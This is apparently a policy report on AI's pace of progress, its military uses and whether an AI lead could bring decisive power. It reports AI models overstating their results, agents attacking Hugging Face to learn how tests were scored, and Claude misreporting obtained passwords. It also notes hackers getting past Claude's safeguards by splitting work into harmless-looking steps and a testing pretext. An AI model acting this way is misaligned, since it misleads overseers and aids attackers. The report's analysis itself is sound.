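METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot judge the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered useful. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration depends more on money than METR's estimate implies, and would be more likely to fade if investment fell.

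In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested a harder part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention. The AI company Prime Intellect had models try to improve training recipes without internet access. The best recipes combined ingredients similar to existing ones, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

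METR found a similar weakness in judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI separately analysed several measures of AI ability and found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

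In late 2026, AI speeds up much of the work around a research idea, but people still supply most of the ideas. Progress could stall if people ran out of good ones, but it is unwise to rely on that. AI has already found original proofs in mathematics, where results can be scored. The training methods in Epoch's test could be scored too, though each attempt took an expensive experiment. Cheaper experiments or better models might be enough for AI to come up with original ideas there as well.

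### A plateau on paper

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. The scenarios are meant as planning aids, not forecasts. In the slowest, "The Plateau", developers run short of high-quality data around the end of 2025. They turn to reinforcement learning with automatic graders, but models learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the tasks. A recession and disappointing profits then cut off funding for larger data centres.

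In this scenario, progress at the frontier has nearly stopped by late 2026. Companies turn to smaller, cheaper models that run on phones and laptops. Talk of an AI arms race fades because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive edge. The United States and China keep investing in AI for cyber operations, but as one priority among many.

In 2026, AI agents actually became much more capable, and funding for data centres continued. The scenario was right about one mechanism, cheating on tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a program scored their tests. This cheating has not stopped progress so far, but it would matter more if developers had to rely on automatic graders for work that is harder to check.

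The scenario's two endings look identical to everyone involved until an enormous training run in 2027. In one, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and people spend the following years putting existing models to good use. In the other, the run succeeds. Competitors hire away the company's researchers, and within four months a rival has a similar model, whose weights it later releases. By the end of the year, outsiders have removed the safeguards, and criminals use the model for a wave of automated hacking.

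### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities keep growing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They treat inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products as separate steps. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and the work inside them. Hospitals and banks likewise have to test AI, retrain staff and change their rules before they can depend on it.

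Kapoor commented most recently on METR's November results. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

This view helps explain why AI does so much better on tests than inside companies. It fits software development less well, where coding agents went from novel to routine in about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Slow adoption gives a government time to adapt its schools and labour laws. It is less reassuring to a government that fears a single secret project in a rival's data centre, because that project might be dangerous without being widely adopted.

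### What a stall would change between rivals

In an agreed halt, each government gives up something it could probably build, so it must be confident that its rival is giving it up too. If progress stalls, neither government can build it, so there is no agreement to break and neither has to fear being the only one holding back. While it lasts, a stall removes the hardest problem facing advocates of a halt.

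A stall would also erode the leader's advantage. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber abilities, about the same as China's overall lag. If the leading models stopped improving, followers would probably match them within a year or two. Model weights would then be less worth guarding or stealing, and governments would have more reason to care about who could use the same models on a larger scale.

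Rivals' behaviour would depend on the cause of the stall. If chips or money ran short, a government could hope to end the stall by paying for larger data centres, and might suspect its rival of doing the same. If progress required a new idea, extra spending might not produce one, and a discovery might spread quickly as researchers changed jobs. If AI stalled only at tasks that are hard to check, it could continue to improve at hacking, where software can immediately test whether an attack has worked. Two states might then race in cyber weapons even while general intelligence stalled.

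No government could be sure that the stall would last. The flat stretch in OpenAI's pre-training figures ended after nearly three years, and the public learned about it only when the company chose to publish them. Inspectors under a treaty might notice preparations for a much larger training run, but an unplanned stall would probably have no inspectors, so a state that found a way forward could exploit it for some time before anyone else knew. A cautious government would keep a research programme running in case its rival made the discovery first, and the rival would see that programme and do the same. This is a security dilemma, though milder than today's if both sides believed a breakthrough was unlikely.

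### Ten years at today's level

If AI stopped improving from now until the end of 2036 while chips and factories kept getting better, the United States and China would soon have models of about the same ability, but their armed forces would still have plenty to compete over.

They would compete first over how many copies they could run. A state with ten times the chips can use ten times as many agents to search software for flaws or study satellite images. The United States would begin well ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an estimate that Chinese companies had the equivalent of 1.16 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computers abroad. American export controls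 on chips would therefore still matter a great deal, even if no better model were expected. But ten years might be long enough for China to build the memory industry it lacks. Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba alone were expected to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments this year.

Computing would also get cheaper for both sides. Epoch AI found that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much after ten years. Even without any advance in AI, models that now need a data centre might fit aboard a ship or a large aircraft, where an enemy could not disable them by jamming a radio link.

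Industrial capacity might soon matter more than software. A model that can fly a drone is of little use without drones, batteries, explosives and repair crews. If both sides had equally good AI pilots, the side that could replace its losses faster would have the advantage, and in many kinds of manufacturing that could well be China. A stall might therefore shift the balance towards the state that had been behind in AI.

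Both armed forces would also have to fit the models into their organisations. Much of their data sits in old or separate systems, and officers would need to learn which answers to trust. If Narayanan and Kapoor's account of civilian technology holds for armies, this could take most of the decade, and the force that reorganised sooner would get more out of the same model. A model that stayed the same for years would be easier to test and understand, which should help people keep control of it, but an enemy would also have years to learn how to deceive it.

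All this resembles an ordinary arms competition, which can be costly and can end in war but is unlikely to produce a sudden, permanent winner. The greater danger would come if the stall ended. If a discovery restarted progress at the end of 2036, states would have far more chips than they have today and AI throughout their armed forces, so the first state to make the discovery could use it very quickly. The stall would be a good time to agree on what to do in that event, since neither side would have to give up anything it could already build, but governments might also see the least reason to try then.

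## What armed forces gain from AI, and what that does to human control

Armed forces already benefit from AI that is far weaker than superintelligence. A state that accepted a capability ceiling near today's level could keep these benefits, so it might give up less than its generals fear. But the same uses of AI weaken human control over the use of force, because soldiers have less time to make decisions and fewer chances to change them.

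Much of the recent evidence comes from the war in Ukraine and Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### Intelligence analysis

Satellites and drones collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. AI can look through the images first and mark vehicles, people or buildings for an analyst to check.

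The main American system for this is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and draws a yellow box around each possible target. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts had previously spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

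Faster analysis can also protect troops. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This use of AI does not weaken human control, because a pilot who hears about a missile battery sooner has more time to decide what to do.

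### Target selection

Choosing what to bomb usually involves many people (Defense One, 2026). A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. Specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for each unit. Staff used to move the information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven saves time by bringing much of this work into one program, where a user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack.

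Maven also saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, according to CSIS, while the corps used about 20 people. Exercises are easier than war, but even a much smaller saving would be valuable to an army short of trained analysts.

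In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the operation as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The pace also depended on how many aircraft and bombs were within reach. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. AI probably removed a bottleneck in planning, but we can't tell how large it was from the number of strikes alone.

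The strikes did not settle the war either. Cooper said that US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. AI helped the United States hit more targets, but it could not determine whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

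### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

In Ukraine, the main advantages of AI are resistance to jamming and low cost. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and sends commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out these signals with noise. The link is often worst near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal when the drone drops low, and because the enemy puts jammers near whatever it wants to protect.

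Terminal guidance is one solution. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the pilot can no longer see anything. In a 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attacker would then need only one or two drones for each hit on average, instead of five to ten.

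Such a saving matters greatly in a war that both sides fight largely with drones. Drones of all kinds cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Most of these drones needed no AI to find or follow a target. Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling a drone through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it. Fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. Terminal guidance avoids these problems and needs only a modest computer, so a cap on the largest AI models would not affect it.

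### Cyber operations

Breaking into a well-defended network takes a lot of skilled and tedious work. Hackers have to map the network, look for flaws, write code to exploit them, try passwords and sort through what they steal. AI agents can do much of this, and an attacker can run many of them at once, so a small team can go after many more targets.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers split the work into steps that looked harmless and told Claude that it was testing defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes claimed to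 have obtained passwords that did not work.

Models have become much better at hacking since then. Cyber operations are also unusually easy to automate because an attacker can make up for an unreliable agent by running it again. Unlike a missile strike on the wrong building, which kills people, a failed login often has few consequences, and the agent can usually try another password.

### Planning and logistics

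Planning a campaign means coordinating aircraft, crews, fuel, weapons and timings, all of which may change every hour. Software can revise the plan each time something changes, while a human staff may need days. Supplying an army poses similar problems, since a truck taking ammunition to one unit cannot take fuel to another at the same time.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, this would make the planner at least 1,300 times as productive. In the same interview, Sankar said the technology made American service members 50 times as productive as the adversary. His company sells the software, and the figures are too loose to measure its effect.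 Admiral Cooper, speaking as a user, was less precise. He said AI tools turned processes that had taken hours or sometimes days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop.

### Why adoption limits the gain

An army benefits from a better model only if its people can use it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and many of them considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut.

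The Pentagon's record supports Danzig. In January it announced its third AI acceleration strategy in four years and again told its departments to meet a four-year-old goal of making their data available for AI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In April 2025 government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its larger plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September will probably not exist until late 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

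Adoption can also be quick when a tool is useful. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number has doubled every six months, and CSIS infers from this that Maven had about 80,000 users a year later.

If adoption is the main limit, an army could keep gaining from today's models for years, and would lose less by accepting a ceiling than if it had already put them to full use. This is a good argument for restraint, but a stronger model might need less help to fit into an organisation, because it could clean up the data and connect the old systems itself. Generals might also accept that present models could still bring large gains and yet worry about what a rival could do with better ones. Much of that worry concerns AI that speeds up weapons research and might give one state a decisive advantage, which is separate from the gains described here.

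### A human in, on or out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. If a human is in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. If a human is on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. If humans are out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

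Suppose a pilot marks a supply truck on a road behind the front, and the drone then loses its radio link and finishes the attack on its own. The pilot was in the loop, because a person chose the target. But nobody can call the drone off if an ambulance stops beside the truck ten seconds before impact.

A drone might choose trucks itself and give the pilot five seconds to object. The pilot is then "on the loop", able to veto an attack, but only while the radio works. If the enemy jams it, the drone must either abandon the attack or carry it out unsupervised. Jamming therefore tends to rule out the veto, leaving commanders to choose between approving each target in advance and letting the drone attack without approval.

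Finally, the commander might send the drone to attack any military truck it finds on that road within the next hour. Humans are then out of the loop, although a person still chose the road, the hour and the kind of target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The risk this poses to civilians depends on the surroundings, and is much lower on an empty military road than in a city.

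The three terms also leave out the quality of a person's judgement. An officer is "in the loop" whether they glance at a yellow box for three seconds before pressing a button or study the building for an hour first.

### How military value weakens control

Much of Maven's value comes from needing fewer people per target, which also means each target gets less human attention. If 20 people worked 12-hour shifts and handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. Central Command may have had far more than 20 people working on Iran, and planners had chosen many targets before the war, but the trade-off is the same at any staff size. An army can use the time it saves either to check its targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

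The Pentagon's incentives favour striking more. In a January memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ordered monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI and complete each cycle of an operation. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memo's projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

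In a small version of the security dilemma, rivals push each other to make decisions faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, in November that China's armed forces also want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. If one side takes a minute to approve a strike and the other takes an hour, the slower side may lose its missile launchers while its officers are still checking. That risk gives it a strong reason to check less, even if both sides would prefer a slower war.

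Aguirre's worry that commanders will end up merely approving a machine's advice applies to targeting too. Liao warned that under the pressure of war, commanders may rely on AI recommendations unless clear rules state which decisions belong to people. Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing, since an officer has to find evidence that the machine missed. The person who approves each target may then have little influence on what happens.

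A strike on the first day of the Iran campaign shows how hard it can be to assign blame afterwards. It hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators determined the United States was responsible. By the end of March the Pentagon was looking into whether Maven had played a part. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But people bombed schools and hospitals by mistake long before they had AI, so the strike alone is not evidence that AI makes such errors more common.

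Supporters of these systems reply that AI can make targeting more careful, because software does not get tired and can check every target against the list of protected places. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The evidence from Maven's early use is discouraging, however. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after the military introduced AI there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which alone could explain the rise, and Maven has improved a great deal since then. But its supporters have not yet shown that it makes targeting more careful in practice.

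### United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so rules on these weapons would not restrict a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike.

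The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after a night of argument over a few words. The 128 member countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons, and asked the group to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted the countries to negotiate a binding treaty this year, but they did not agree to do so. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block them, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

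About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, so its position suggests that a country can want both these weapons and rules for them. But Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the protocol, in which case it could support the protocol without expecting to be bound by it.

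The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that governments should act before armies rely on these weapons. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike without human control had already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Until countries agree on new rules, the general laws of war still require attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

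### European and American rules

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by its level of risk, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The law therefore covers a program when a hospital uses it but not when an army does. According to the preamble, national security is the responsibility of each member state, and international law is a better framework for military AI.

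American policy allows more autonomy than officials' statements suggest. Cooper said that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, and Defense One reported in March that Pentagon policy still required people to select all targets. But the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

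The directive at least makes senior officials accountable for the decision to build an autonomous weapon. But it is a policy rather than a law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. In the January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new strategy, which treats delay as the greater danger.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

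Companies that supply AI can also limit its use. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and Maven used Claude as its language model. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's memo ordered officials to put a right to "any lawful use" into all AI contracts within 180 days, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits.

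The company's chief executive refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He objected more fundamentally to surveillance, arguing that AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

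The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, decide how to fight. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand "a simple, commonsense request" and said that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military but said that its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. The Pentagon's position is strongest where lives depend on a system working as its users expect. It is weaker against Amodei's point about reliability, because a legal weapon may still fail.

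President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and in March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

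The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivering it. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory update it. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier that limits how its models are used could count as a risk.

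On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

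The dispute suggests that one company's refusal can delay a military use but probably cannot prevent it. Claude was hard to replace because the Pentagon had relied on a single supplier on its classified networks, and US forces reportedly used it in Iran after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. But OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their models on those networks, and a Pentagon official promised never to depend on one model again. The accord on superintelligence that AI companies reached with the White House in September does not solve this problem, because, as *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) points out, it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

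### The Trump–Xi understanding

In November 2026 Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks recorded the agreement.

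Without a text, it is unclear what the leaders agreed to. Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version might rule out the drone that hunts trucks on its own for an hour, but the second would allow it because a person launched the operation. The second would even allow a president to order a war and leave every strike to machines. Neither version defines involvement or specifies how either country could check what happens inside the other's command posts.

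The understanding still has some value, because it gives diplomats on both sides something to build on and extends an earlier agreement. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House did put in its written account of their meeting. But neither government has any obvious wish to let a machine start a war, so each gives up little by promising to keep people involved in starting major operations. Bessent also said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Both countries could keep to it fully and still build AI as capable as they liked.

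## Could a lead in AI give one state decisive military power?

Many advocates of racing expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, something much larger than winning battles with better targeting and cheaper drones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

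An ordinary military advantage falls far short of decisive power. The political scientist James Fearon gives two examples in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but it only gained territory from a weaker neighbour without nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea or make it give up its weapons. A decisive lead in AI would have to work even against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

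### From faster research to dominance

AI might give one state decisive military power by speeding up its research. A state with thousands of copies of an AI that could do a good scientist's work might develop weapons and defences much faster than its rivals, perhaps including some they could not counter. Recursive self-improvement might also widen its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

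History offers some support for the idea that a lead in AI could give one state decisive military power. Pruet and colleagues argue that general advances in technology have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Steamships and quinine, a treatment for malaria, let European armies reach places that had been safe from them.

A lead in AI could also bring a sudden military gain without any new weapon. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. Suppose one side's AI can reliably plan eight decisions ahead and the other's only six. The side with the better AI can set traps that cause harm at the seventh decision, and the other side will not see them coming. A modest improvement in planning might therefore give a state many new options at once, although hidden information and bad luck make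 it harder to plan ahead in war than in chess.

### A century of undersea sensing in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. At that pace, navies in 2040 would have the science they would otherwise expect in 2130.

This would threaten the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The United States, Britain, France and Russia rely on them to retaliate after a surprise attack, because an enemy cannot destroy them without finding them. The US Navy plans to build 12 submarines of the new Columbia class. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In the example, before the last of the 12 goes on its first patrol, science is already fifty years past the level planners expected when that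 submarine retires.

AI might help navies detect submarines magnetically. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Detectors made with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can pick up very small disturbances, but the superconductors have to be kept extremely cold. If AI found ones that worked at higher temperatures, navies could more easily spread detectors over large areas of sea. Pruet and colleagues write that AI is beginning to show promise in finding such materials, though they knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

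The tenfold increase is an assumption, but a smaller one would still upset the navy's plans. If the pace of progress only tripled from 2030, the science expected in 2080 would arrive by about 2047, when the later Columbia submarines would still be fairly new. The example is less convincing about the attack itself, because an enemy would have to build the detectors, cover an ocean with them, follow every submarine and destroy them all before any could fire.

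### Will AI speed up military science?

Experts disagree about the first step of the argument, that AI will substantially speed up science. Pruet and colleagues note that Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's warning that AI might slow science by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. In February, Pruet and colleagues thought the case for a substantial speed-up was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of one.

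AI's recent mathematical proofs make it harder to argue that it cannot make discoveries, but a submarine detector, unlike a proof, needs trials at sea. Suppose a weapon normally takes five years to design and five to test. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast and testing takes as long as before, the project takes five and a half years instead of ten, so military research is less than twice as fast overall. Better simulations could shorten the testing, but a government that relied on a weapon tested only on a computer would be taking a great risk.

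### Can nuclear deterrence survive?

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to let a state do either with much confidence. An attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

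The defender can also make the attack harder. It can build decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improve, it can use missiles that change course unpredictably or weapons that do not fly. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks it did so partly because it worried about American missile defences. He also passes on a colleague's suggestion. If AI makes submarines easy to find in the oceans, Andrew Lim suggests, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not follow.

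Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, claiming that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm its nuclear rivals. The best reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion, raised in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, is that states change their nuclear forces very slowly and might never catch up if an enemy's science moved much faster. A country can build decoys or disperse its trucks fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine takes more than a decade. Fearon accepts that politics and organisation would affect how fast and how well a state responded.

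Some responses would be dangerous in themselves. Rendall and colleagues think that a weaker state falling further behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear retaliation, as a precedent. Fearon suggests that a state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's country in advance. This would preserve deterrence but create terrible risks of accident or theft. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without making any state dominant.

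A cyberattack might avoid some of these obstacles, since it needs no new factories. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee in 2025 that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike", meaning one so complete that the victim could not strike back by cyber means, according to The Washington Times (2025). Preventing nuclear retaliation is harder. Fearon expects that an attack on a country's nuclear command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

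### Theft, copying and the size of the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI would be decisive. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. A state's military advantage would then depend on the size of its lead, and rivals have several ways to keep that lead small.

Rivals can steal a model's weights. On a five-level security scale, only the top level would protect a company from the most capable state hackers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally at level two or three. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens, the small units of data that models process,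 from American models. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

However, rivals cannot distil a model that its owner never lets outsiders use, and if they stole it, they would not learn which weapons the owner had already designed with it. A state might therefore have a large secret lead in weapons even if its rivals' commercial models were almost as good as its own.

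Those who expect a decisive lead also reply that a self-improving AI could improve faster than anyone could copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that such rapid improvement makes losing control more likely. This gives the leader good reason to doubt that it would win, but it is much less reassuring for the country behind, which could suffer whether the leader kept control or lost it.

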